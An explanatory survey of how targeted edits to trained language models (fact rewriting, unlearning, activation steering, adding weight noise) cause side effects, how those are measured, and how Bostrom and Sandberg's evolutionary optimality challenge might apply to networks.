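# When targeted edits to trained neural networks cause unexpected side effects

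## Kinds of edit and how their side effects are measured

A targeted edit is a change to the internals of a trained neural network that is meant to alter one thing and leave the rest alone. Researchers make such edits to correct an outdated fact, remove private or dangerous information, or shift how a model behaves, because retraining a large model from scratch is far too expensive for a small correction. A side effect is any change in behaviour outside the edit's target. A side effect in which the model loses an ability is usually called collateral damage.

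The standard example is an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for rewriting single facts in language models, the networks that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. The project's website shows the edit made to GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, by changing a small set of those parameters. The edited model repeated the new fact and also used the new location in responding to related prompts. It treated the tower as being in Rome when given a prompt about travelling from Berlin, and suggested places in Rome when given one about nearby sights.

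If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the tower is presumably now in Italy, but the Louvre surely shouldn't move too. The request doesn't settle whether the tower was built in Rome or moved there later. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that an edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation, and that even a simple new fact can fit several possible worlds. For example, if the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, it would be unclear which address the model should give instead.

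In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call the changes that an edit implies for other facts "ripple effects", and the number of facts affected the edit's "severity". Moving Rome from Italy to France would change many facts, including the Colosseum's country and the city's language, while giving the musician Prince a new sibling would change few. Anyone measuring side effects therefore has to decide first which facts should stay the same.

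### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights, or parameters, are the stored numbers it uses to compute these probabilities. There are often billions of them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from a particular prompt when making a prediction.

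Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position the network carries a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. This running total is the residual stream, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a shared channel that the network's components read from and write to. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, with normalisation steps left out,

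$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the stream at token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the feed-forward layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward layer works on one position by itself. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final token into next-token probabilities. Since the contributions simply add up, whatever an edit writes into the stream at one layer is there for all the later layers to read.

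The feed-forward layer matters most for editing facts. The first of its two weight matrices turns the incoming vector into a pattern of activity across thousands of units, or neurons, and the second turns that pattern into the vector that joins the stream. Many researchers treat this as a memory in which the pattern that "Eiffel Tower" sets off is the key, and the output carrying the tower's properties, including its location in Paris, is the value. The layer's output can also be written as a sum over neurons, $\sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i$, in which each neuron has a fixed output vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ and the prompt determines only how strongly, $a_i$, it contributes. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) note in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* that a change to $\mathbf{v}_i$ therefore applies wherever the network uses that neuron, not only in the sentence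 the editor had in mind.

Gradient descent sets a model's weights by adjusting them to lower or raise a quantity called the objective. For language models, the objective is usually a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The training program measures the loss on a batch of text, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Pretraining does this over trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and supplies most of the model's facts and skills. Later training, on chosen examples or with rewards for good outputs, turns the model into something like an assistant. A targeted edit comes after this training and uses a tiny fraction of the computation.

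### Three families of edit

The first kind of edit rewrites facts in the weights. It treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris) and replaces the object. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to do this. One is to find the weights that seem to hold the fact and change them. The other is to train a second model to predict the right change.

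Unlearning also changes weights, but it usually aims to remove a whole body of knowledge without replacing it with a new answer. The editor supplies a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data on which performance should be preserved. The ideal result is the model that training would have produced without the forget set. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from suppression, which blocks an output but leaves the knowledge recoverable. In practice the categories overlap. For example, Hakimi and colleagues edit weights to stop a model from reproducing a memorised passage, but do not claim to have removed the underlying information.

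In activation steering, the editor adds a steering vector to the residual stream while the model runs, without changing the weights. In the simplest recipe, that vector is the average activation on examples showing some behaviour minus the average on examples without it, multiplied by a strength the editor chooses by judgement.

| Intervention | What changes | How long it lasts | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
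| Rewriting facts | A few weight matrices, usually | Every later use of the model | Restore a saved copy of the weights |
| Unlearning | Weights, often across many layers | Every later use, if it works | Restore a saved copy; recovery by any other route counts as failure |
| Activation steering | Activations only | While the vector is switched on | Stop adding the vector |
| Prompt or retrieval | The input text | One conversation or query | Delete the text |

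The last row is the alternative to editing weights, which is to supply new facts in the input. A user can write "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" at the top of a prompt, or software can fetch the relevant entry from an external store when a question needs it. Because the weights don't change, a question with no relevant entry goes to the original network. This method requires a longer input and a lookup at each query, whereas edited weights add no computation at run time, and a prompt can't delete anything from the network. Still, a simple baseline of this kind beat the weight-editing methods in tests by Cohen and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues.

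### Measures for a rewritten fact

Efficacy, or reliability, is whether the edit worked, for example whether the model now completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". The strict version of the test requires "Rome" to be the most likely answer, while the lenient version requires only that it be more likely than "Paris". Generalization is the same test on paraphrases, such as "To see the Eiffel Tower, book a hotel in".

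Locality, also called specificity, is the share of unrelated queries whose answers stay the same after the edit. Researchers most often build these queries from other subjects for which the old answer is true. In CounterFact, the test set that Meng and colleagues built from 21,919 false facts, each edit comes with ten of these neighbourhood prompts. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a prompt might ask where the Louvre is, and the model passes if it still gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome".

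Portability is whether the edit reaches the conclusions that follow from it. If an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location, the model should also name the matching country, and it should apply the change when asked about *la tour Eiffel*. Cohen and colleagues break portability into separate tests, which they illustrate with Prince's siblings. If Prince gains a brother, Prince should become that brother's sibling, and the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records should change too, since Prince was the founder. The tests also check that the edit doesn't reach too far, so Prince's existing sister must remain his sister and his mother must stay the same. Portability is also the hardest measure to write an answer key for. In an example from Hase and colleagues, a model that learns some animal is a vertebrate should revise the chance that it is venomous, but nobody can say by how much.

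All of these score an answer as right or wrong. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead compares the full list of next-token probabilities before the edit, $P$, with the list after it, $P^*$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P^*) = \sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose that, for a prompt about the Louvre, the original model gives "Paris" 0.6, "France" 0.3 and "Rome" 0.1, and the edited model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The top answer is still "Paris", so a locality test records no change. But the divergence is about 0.30, and the edited model will produce "Rome" four times as often as the original if both sample words from these probabilities.

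General benchmarks measure side effects further from the edit. Researchers run standard tests before and after the edit, such as MMLU for knowledge of school and university subjects or MATH for competition mathematics problems. If a model answers fewer algebra questions correctly after an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location, something has gone wrong that questions about Paris would not detect.

### Measures for unlearning and steering

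Unlearning has two measures: forget loss, the model's loss on the forget set, which should rise, and retain loss, its loss on the retain set, which should not. The *TOFU* benchmark (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on 200 invented authors, with twenty questions about each, and then requires it to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. If Carmen Montenegro is among those, the model should assign a lower probability to "historical fiction" as her genre, while its answers about the other authors should stay the same. *Confess What You Know* (2026) reports damage as the rise in retain loss above a starting value of 0.45. On the usual per-token scale, 0.45 means that the model gave the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 64 per cent.

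Damaging a model can easily raise its loss on the data it is meant to forget, so a high loss doesn't show that the model behaves as if it had never seen that data. Maini and colleagues therefore compute a truth ratio, the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded right answer. They compare the distribution of this ratio with that of a model trained without the invented authors to be forgotten. They also test the model on subjects increasingly distant from the forgotten data: the remaining invented authors, real authors, and facts about the world. Xu and colleagues add measures rarely used in fact editing, including whether the knowledge can be deliberately recovered and whether it returns after later updates.

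Steering can be applied at different strengths, so a score at a single strength is not very informative. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have a language model grade how clearly each response expresses the intended concept, from 0 to 2. At each strength, they also subtract the steered model's scores for fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and refusals from the unsteered model's scores on the same prompts. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) measures the same trade-off as a frontier, the largest gain in the steered behaviour for a given permitted loss of capability. Side effects on other behaviours are measured as cross-effects, the changes in one behaviour that come from steering a different one. For example, steering a model towards politeness might also make it agree more readily with false statements.

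### How a damaged model can score well on locality

Locality scores come from a handful of probes, so they can detect only the side effects those probes test for. An older test set, zsRE, pairs each edit with one unrelated fact, which can be about any subject. Meng and colleagues conceded that this is "not a sensitive measure of model damage", since spillover is most likely among neighbouring subjects. CounterFact instead uses probes about neighbouring subjects. It also checks separately whether the edited model's writing has become repetitive, but it doesn't test arithmetic or distant facts.

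The standard probes can miss side effects even close to the edit. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) edited a small model to place the Louvre in Rome. Once a prompt had mentioned the Louvre, the model also continued "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The standard probes don't trigger this error because they never mention the edited subject. They also miss a jump in the probability of "Vatican" because they compare only "Paris" and "Rome". When the researchers put the edit's own sentence before each probe, locality fell far more for models edited by the leading methods than for the unedited model.

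*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined problems with the scoring itself, using Llama-3-8B, an open model. Researchers in this field tend to test on older models, partly because newer ones may have seen the test sets in training. For only about a third of the zsRE locality questions did the answer key agree with the model's answer before any edit. The other two thirds can hardly show whether an edit preserved the model's knowledge.

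They then made 2,000 edits at once with a common method that includes a penalty for disturbing other facts, and weakened that penalty by a factor of ten thousand. As the penalty weakened, the CounterFact locality score, which compares the old answer with the new one, fell from 89.7 to 87.1 per cent. The share of probes on which the original and edited models had the same most likely next token fell much further, from 95.4 to 74.1 per cent. At the method's usual setting, nearly a quarter of the probes had a new top token, although the locality score was 87.7 per cent, only 1.6 points below the untouched model's 89.3.

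Some of that drift is harmless. If a model switches from "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" to "MIT", its answer means the same thing, but both the top-token comparison and the KL divergence count the switch as change. In this study, both measures also cover only the first token of the answer. They are better for detecting possible harm than for measuring it, and showing real loss still requires a benchmark on which the edited model fails items it used to get right.

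Tests of unlearning have a similar weakness. If the forget set and the retain set cover very different subjects, a method can look precise without having to separate closely related knowledge. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) warns that many benchmarks are built this way. Its example of a harder case is a question about treating migraine with Botox, where harmless medical knowledge overlaps with the knowledge behind a biological weapon. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) found that a broader set of questions made every method it tested appear to remove less of the target knowledge and damage more of the rest. For steering, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) observes that researchers usually check for side effects only afterwards, on a few measures they choose themselves.

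## The evolutionary test for changing an optimized system

It would help to know before making an edit whether it is likely to do hidden damage. Doctors face a similar problem because they intervene in bodies they only partly understand. Some diets and drugs that health authorities recommended based on large trials later turned out to be harmful.

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) proposed a test for human enhancements, meaning interventions that improve some part of the body or mind beyond its normal healthy state or add a new capacity, such as a magnetic sense. Natural selection has produced brains and immune systems far more complex than anything engineers can build, so anyone who proposes an easy improvement to them should be able to explain why people don't have it already. In a revised version of the argument, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg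 and van der Merwe (2021) ask, if the change would be beneficial, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?"

Bostrom and colleagues compare this to Chesterton's fence, the writer G. K. Chesterton's advice not to remove a fence across a road before finding out what it is for. They also liken evolution to a surpassingly great engineer. A much worse engineer might still do better where this comparison is obviously false, and they sort those cases into altered tradeoffs, incapacity and value discordance.

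### Three answers to the challenge

Altered tradeoffs can explain why evolution hasn't already made a helpful change, if the body now faces demands or resources different from those it evolved under. For most of human history, food was scarce and unreliable, so craving fat and sugar and storing the calories helped people survive. Where food is always within reach, the same appetite causes obesity, diabetes and early death. Reducing it could help people today even though it would have harmed their ancestors.

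This answer is only as reliable as the account of the tradeoff behind it. Sleep saves energy, which people with plenty of food no longer need to do, but it also has other functions that scientists understand poorly, and nobody has shown that those matter less than they used to. Plentiful food is therefore not enough to show that stimulants such as modafinil pass the test.

Incapacity means that natural selection could not have produced the change, or hasn't produced it yet. It comes in three forms. One is fundamental inability. For example, cells cannot make a titanium skeleton or diamond tooth enamel, however useful these would be. Bostrom and colleagues add that selection must have been unable to produce the benefit by any method, not just the proposed one. If it could have produced the same benefit another way, we still need to explain why it didn't.

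Another form is the local optimum, a state that any small change makes worse although a larger change might make it better. The human appendix may be an example. Appendicitis was often fatal before surgery and antibiotics, so our ancestors might have been better off without an appendix. But people with a smaller appendix seem to get appendicitis more often, so selection could not shrink the organ gradually without first increasing that risk, whereas a surgeon can remove it all at once.

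The remaining form is lag, in which a useful trait has not yet had time to spread. Most adults lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk. Genes that preserve this ability have been spreading for only 5,000 to 10,000 years, since people began to keep dairy animals, and about 35 per cent of adults can now digest lactose. Lactase pills can supply the missing enzyme to the rest. Such delays are normal. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it, and even one that raises fitness by 10 per cent takes 92 generations.

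Value discordance explains why evolution hasn't already made a change when people want something that selection did not favour. Contraceptives are the clearest example, since it is obvious why humans haven't evolved an easy way to switch off their own fertility. But if selection did not favour a change because it lowers fitness, the change has a drawback, and whoever proposes it should be able to name that drawback and be willing to accept it. Contraceptives lower fitness by preventing pregnancy, which is what the user wants. The drawback of a pill for better memory is much less clear, and people might not accept it if they knew what it was. Bostrom and colleagues mention the "Doogie" mice, which scientists engineered to have better memories and which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

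### Defects and defences

Sometimes the trait that a doctor wants to remove is useful to the patient. Bostrom and Sandberg took much of their approach from evolutionary medicine, a field that the biologist George Williams and the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse did much to establish. Williams and Nesse distinguished defects, such as seizures, in which something has broken, from defences, such as most fevers, in which the body raises its own temperature while it fights an infection. Fever increases the metabolic rate by about 13 per cent for every degree Celsius, and natural selection would probably have removed a response that uses so much energy if it had no benefit.

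Doctors can still be right to suppress a defence. The immune system attacks a transplanted kidney for the same reason that it attacks a parasite, and doctors suppress the attack because they know that this foreign tissue is keeping the patient alive. In the terms of the challenge, this is a case of altered tradeoffs, because the doctors' knowledge is a new resource. The distinction does rule out removing a trait merely because it is unpleasant or looks like a malfunction.

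### What an answer is worth

If nobody has a plausible idea of why the trait is the way it is, Bostrom and colleagues advise doctors to be cautious, though long experience with a treatment or good results in animals may be reason enough to go ahead. The worst case is when the trait is well understood and that understanding supports none of the three answers, because the doctor then has strong grounds to expect the intervention to fail or backfire. If one of the answers does hold, this particular reason for pessimism goes away. If there are several incompatible accounts of the trait, some favourable to the intervention and some not, the doctor has to weigh them like any other uncertain evidence.

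Even a good answer to the challenge shows only why a benefit is possible, and the method used to get it may have other effects. Low-dose aspirin has a good answer, because fast blood clotting was worth its risks when people were often wounded, but many people today would do better with slower clotting. Aspirin can also irritate the stomach, which has nothing to do with the tradeoff between bleeding and clots. Bostrom and Sandberg make the same point about obesity. Their argument removes one general reason for leaving appetite alone, but it can't show whether a pill, a diet or hypnotherapy would be the safest way to change it.

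The side effects of network edits can also come from two sources. Some result from the change itself and would follow however anyone made it. Others come from the method, such as changing a weight that the network also uses for something else. The optimality challenge can help predict the first kind but is almost no help with the second. An answer suggesting that the change is safe is not evidence that the method's side effects are small.

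For the same reason, Bostrom and Sandberg offer the challenge as a complement to clinical trials. It can help researchers decide which interventions to test and how far to trust an encouraging trial, since harm may be subtle or slow to appear. Someone who understood every relevant pathway in the body would not need it.

The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected in 2011 that the argument exaggerates how close evolution comes to optimal designs. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the test is meant to find the places where evolution falls short. They add that someone who overrates evolution will raise too many false alarms, so an intervention that passes even this person's test deserves more confidence. The reply is fair, but each false alarm may mean giving up something useful. The reply also doesn't address the test's reliance on plausible accounts of why a trait exists, which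 are easy to invent and hard to check.

### From organisms to networks

We can apply the challenge to a network by treating the training data as the ancestral environment and the training objective as fitness. The question is then why, if a proposed change would improve the network, training has not already made it.

No one seems to have published a study of this question in trained networks, although several authors have borrowed related ideas from medicine or evolution. Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, proposes a clinical science of AI models. The paper classes rewriting facts in the weights as targeted therapy, retraining all the weights as closer to chemotherapy, and changing the prompt as non-invasive. Jeong describes the therapeutic part as entirely theoretical. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026) applies the medical word for harm caused by treatment to the safety training of language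 models. Both works treat changes to a model as medicine, but classifying treatments does not explain why training left the model as it is. Applying the evolutionary test to trained networks is therefore a way of organizing the evidence, not an established result.

The closest work to this test is Naomi Saphra's research on how networks develop during training. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra adapts a famous line by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky to argue that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of gradient descent. Saphra's example is an image classifier with neurons that respond strongly only to one class, such as cats. The network performed better when researchers prevented these neurons from developing during training, even though they look essential.

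That result concerns what happens if the neurons never form, not what happens if they are removed afterwards. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, an allegory about AI research, describes how the two can have different effects. A language model may develop attention components specialized in syntax early in training and later stop relying on them. By then they may be entangled with the rest of the network, as part of subnetworks that generate noise and cancel it out. An editor who deletes such a component because it seems useless may remove the part that cancels the noise.

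The three answers have fairly natural counterparts in neural networks. Altered tradeoffs apply when a network has to work in a world that differs from its training data, for example because a country has elected a new prime minister since the text was collected. They also apply when the demands on the network change. In an online discussion, *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, one contributor points out that training a model on deliberately misleading inputs makes it more robust but generally worse at everything else. Similarly, ordinary bacteria outcompete antibiotic-resistant ones when there are no antibiotics. If a model trained on misleading inputs moves to a setting where nobody attacks it, some of its caution makes it perform worse without protecting it from anything.

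Fundamental inability is easy to find, because gradient descent only adjusts the weights a network already has and cannot attach a database or a calculator. Local optima are harder to establish. Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, describes some evidence. Saphra's co-authors trained text classifiers from different random starting points, and the models fell into separate clusters that handled unfamiliar inputs differently. As training continued, models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it, although some models moved to a better cluster. So training can get stuck in a local optimum, but many editing methods also use gradient descent to calculate their changes. An editor who justifies an edit on these grounds should be able to explain what it can do that more training could not.

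Lag applies when training stopped too early, and value discordance applies whenever the editor wants something other than what the objective rewarded. Pretraining rewards a model for accurately predicting its training text, including the mistakes and insults in it, while most users would prefer true and civil answers. Value discordance can be hard to distinguish from an altered tradeoff. A model that gives a former prime minister's name when asked for the current one shows an altered tradeoff. Repeating a popular myth that was already false when people wrote it down is better classified as value discordance, because the objective rewarded predicting the myth.

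### What an edit costs near an optimum

For networks the challenge also has a mathematical form, which biology can rarely offer. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights, $L$ the training loss, and $d$ the change that an edit makes to the weights. For a small edit, a Taylor expansion gives

$$L(\theta + d) - L(\theta) \;\approx\; g \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d$$

Here $g$, the gradient, contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. $H$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives, which describe how those slopes change as the weights change. At a minimum of the loss, every slope is zero, because otherwise a small step downhill would lower the loss. The term $g \cdot d$ is therefore zero, which leaves only the curvature term. That term cannot be negative at a minimum, so no small edit can lower the training loss.

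The size of the damage depends heavily on direction. Along a single direction with curvature $c$, a step of length $s$ costs $\tfrac{1}{2} c s^2$. Take a network with one sharp direction, where the curvature is 100, and one flat direction, where it is 0.01. A step of 0.1 costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01 \times 0.1^2 = 0.00005$$

Moving the weights a given distance does ten thousand times as much damage in the sharp direction as in the flat one. To do 0.5 damage, an edit would have to move the weights by 10 in the flat direction, a hundred times as far as in the sharp one. Small errors in an edit's direction can therefore do a lot of damage. If an edit moves the weights by 1 in the flat direction and accidentally by 0.05 in the sharp one, the intended movement does 0.005 damage and the accidental movement does 0.125, or 96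 per cent of the total.

Real networks have this kind of lopsided shape. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) use the same expansion to design an editing method, and cite earlier studies in which the loss was sharp in a few directions and flat in most others. They tested the idea on a network small enough to calculate the curvature exactly. The network had learned to recognize handwritten digits, and they edited it to recognize clothing. Confining the changes to the flat directions best preserved its ability to recognize digits.

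So far the editor has wanted nothing except a lower training loss. Suppose instead that the editor cares about some other quantity, such as politeness, which rises with slope $b$ along the direction of the edit. Nothing in training has forced this slope to be zero. A step of length $s$ then gains about $bs$ and costs $\tfrac{1}{2} c s^2$, so the cost per unit of gain is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2} c s^2}{b s} = \frac{c s}{2b}$$

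The loss added per unit of gain grows in proportion to the size of the edit. With $b = 1$ and $c = 100$, a step of 0.01 gains 0.01 and adds 0.005 to the loss, or half a unit of loss per unit of gain. A step of 0.02 gains 0.02 and adds 0.02 to the loss. A step of 0.1 gains 0.1 and adds 0.5, or five units of loss per unit of gain. The first small step towards a new goal therefore adds very little loss, but each further step of the same size adds more, so a large change in behaviour along a sharp direction does much more damage per unit of gain than a slight one.

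In these terms, each answer to the challenge is a way in which the argument from zero slope can fail.

| Answer | Why an improvement is still available |
|---|---|
| Altered tradeoffs | The slope is zero on the training data, but the loss on today's inputs has a different slope |
| Fundamental inability | The improvement needs something other than a change to the existing weights |
| Local optimum | The slope is zero, but a better point lies further away than a small step can reach |
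| Lag | Training stopped before the slope reached zero |
| Value discordance | The editor's own measure has a slope where the training loss has none |

Experiments on activation steering have found a similar pattern. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) added steering vectors of increasing strength to the open model Llama 2 13B. They pushed the base model towards refusing harmful requests and disagreeing with racist statements, and pushed the assistant-trained version the opposite way. The steered behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the strength at first, then levelled off. The probability of answering general knowledge questions correctly was highest with little or no steering and fell slowly at first, roughly with the square of the strength. At a strength of 2.5, the behaviour had reversed, while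 the loss of accuracy was still modest.

Wolf and colleagues also derived these curves mathematically, but their proof gets the square by assuming that a steering vector shifts the model's scores for right and wrong answers at random. The proof doesn't need training to have reached an optimum, so the experiment is consistent with the Taylor argument but doesn't test it. The experiment also changed activations, and a change to the weights could behave differently.

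The argument doesn't rule out side effects on particular kinds of text, because $L$ is an average over all the training text, and its slope can be zero even when the slope for one kind of text isn't. Suppose half the text is French and half is German, and a change to the weights raises the loss on French by 3 per unit of movement and lowers the loss on German by 3. These effects cancel in the average, so $L$ doesn't change to first order. But a step of 0.01 still raises the loss on French by 0.03, which harms someone who uses the model only for French. A small increase in $L$ is therefore compatible with real damage to a particular ability, especially one that was rare in the training data.

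### Where the analogy is weak

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, and for language models it usually hasn't. Ikram and colleagues note that developers typically stop before convergence to avoid overfitting, where the model starts to fit the quirks of its training text. They also note that any set of examples an editor can assemble is only a proxy for the original training data. They therefore replace the difference in loss with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the part of the change that is linear in the model's outputs and again leaves only a curvature term. This method works for limiting how far an edit moves the outputs, but it doesn't address whether the network was at an optimum. If some slope remains, some edits will improve the network even by its own training objective, and researchers have found changes to trained weights that improve performance on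 a task.

A language model is also trained on several objectives in sequence, and the later ones move the weights away from where pretraining left them. The final weights need not be a minimum of any of these objectives, so anyone applying the challenge has to specify a training stage. An editor who wants a politer model can reasonably answer that pretraining never rewarded politeness. But that answer is weak if later training rewarded politeness for weeks and the model is still rude. In that case the editor should suspect that politeness conflicts with something else the later training rewarded.

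Gradient descent also differs from natural selection in how it searches. A forum post, *why mesa optimization is less likely under gradient descent*, points out that gradient descent changes many weights at once, so each change need not be useful by itself, as it would have to be to spread through a population. This makes some of the traps that hold back evolution less likely in networks, and weakens incapacity as an answer. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which is about whether AI capabilities will suddenly leap ahead, adds that most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies, whereas AI developers put their computing power into training a single large model. On that view, a fact stored in a network's weights is more like something a person has learned than like a gene. People revise single memories all the time without much harm, so the medical examples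 may make edits to facts look more dangerous than they are.

The practical differences are larger still. An editor can try a change on a copy of the network as often as the budget allows and restore the original weights afterwards, whereas a doctor cannot test a drug on a disposable copy of a patient. A poor answer to the challenge is therefore a weaker reason to abandon an edit than to abandon a drug, and mainly a reason to test the edited copy more widely before anyone relies on it.

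Researchers can also check their explanations, which is seldom possible for evolutionary explanations about the Pleistocene. Some open language models, such as the Pythia series, come with copies of the weights saved throughout training. A researcher who suspects that a component is a useless leftover can use these copies to see when it appeared and whether any ability appeared with it. But few companies release such copies, and outsiders even more rarely see more than one training run of a large model.

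## Changes to trained weights that improve a task

By the Taylor argument, no small change to the weights can lower the training loss of a network that is already at a minimum. But people usually edit a network to make it better at a particular task, such as solving arithmetic problems or recalling facts, rather than to lower its training loss, and training may have left room for improvement there. If even crude changes to the weights can improve performance on such tasks, the optimality challenge is a weaker reason to expect an edit to fail.

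### Adding random noise

The crudest change is random noise. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, took Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They added a small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.005, and tested the noisy copy. Then they went back to the original weights and tried again with fresh noise, hundreds of times. To describe the results they defined the solution density, the probability that noise raises a model's score on a task by at least some margin $m$:

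$$\delta(m) = \mathbb{P}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\,s(\theta + \epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the original weights, $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\sigma$ is the noise's standard deviation and $s$ is the score. If a model scores 60 per cent and 50 of its 500 noisy copies score at least 65 per cent, the density at a margin of five points is 0.1.

The share of noisy copies that matched or beat the original model rose steadily with model size. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, it rose from 0 per cent for the smallest model to 64 per cent for the largest. On Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8 to 60 per cent.

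The large models' figures are only a little above what chance would produce. If noise changed some answers at random, with as many becoming right as becoming wrong, about half of the copies would match or beat the original. The density also rose with model size at higher margins, including five points, which is better evidence, although many of those gains could still be shallow.

Gan and Isola also tested whether the copies that do well on one task do well on others. They ran 500 noisy copies on seven tasks covering mathematics, programming, chemistry and putting the sentences of a story in order, and ranked the copies on each task. They then calculated spectral discordance, which is one minus the average correlation between the rankings. It is 0 if the same copies lead on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. Spectral discordance grew with model size, and Gan and Isola conclude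 that the copies are specialists, which gain on one task and lose on others.

The measure supports a weaker conclusion. A discordance of 1 means that the rankings are unrelated, while opposed rankings would push it above 1, to at most 1.17 with seven tasks. The ranks also compare the noisy copies with one another, so a copy that ranks low in chemistry may still be as good at it as the original model. But if the rankings are unrelated, an editor can't infer from a gain in arithmetic how performance in chemistry has changed.

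A much smaller experiment suggests why noise can improve a trained network. Gan and Isola trained a little network to continue curves, such as straight lines, sine waves and sawtooth waves, then looked for noise in its weights that would make it better at continuing straight lines. Noise could not improve the network when it had been trained only on straight lines, because it was already close to perfect, but when it had been trained on all the kinds of curve, some noisy copies did clearly better than the original. A short stretch of curve can be the start of several different shapes, and training on a mixture favours predictions that allow for all of them. Noise that happens to shift the predictions towards straight lines therefore helps when every test is a straight line.

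The presumption that training has already found the improvement held when the test was the same as the training task, but failed when the test was only one part of it. The French and German example in the Taylor argument illustrates the same point.

### Choosing the best copies and letting them vote

Gan and Isola turned the finding into RandOpt, a training method that uses no gradients. It makes 5,000 noisy copies of a model, scores each on 200 examples of the task, and keeps the best 50. For each new question, RandOpt gets an answer from all 50 copies and returns the most common one.

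They compared this, with the same budget of training computation, with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that adjust the weights over hundreds of steps to earn more reward for correct answers. On Countdown, RandOpt raised the assistant version of OLMo-3, an open model with seven billion parameters, from 64.8 to 85.0 per cent, while PPO reached 69.0 and GRPO 68.5. On a chemistry task, GRPO scored 51.0 and RandOpt 43.0. The comparison favours RandOpt because it uses fifty answers to each question, while the others used one. When the other methods also used voting, they reached about 79 per cent on Countdown.

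Part of the gain also comes from formatting. Gan and Isola broke down the results of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. On 19.0 per cent of the questions, the original model found the right number but wrote it in a form that the marking program rejected. On 12.3 per cent, the original model's number was wrong and the vote produced the right one, and on 0.7 per cent the vote replaced a right answer with a wrong one. So about three fifths of the gain came from putting the answer where the marking program expected it. Much of GRPO's gain also came from formatting.

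Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the improvements and then got them without changing any weights. They instead biased each voter towards some tokens and against others by adding its own fixed set of random numbers to the output scores at every step. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised OLMo-3's score from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, while adding noise to the weights reached 74.7 per cent with the same number of tries. A plain vote among ordinary sampled answers, with no selection, reached 77.7 per cent.

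Two of their other results are more discouraging for anyone hoping to edit a model. Averaging weights to obtain a single network raised the score on Countdown only from 66.6 to 68.4 per cent. In chemistry, a small Qwen model with noisy weights scored 24.9 per cent, largely by giving the most common answer to 76 per cent of the questions, and it would have scored 31.9 per cent by giving that answer to all of them.

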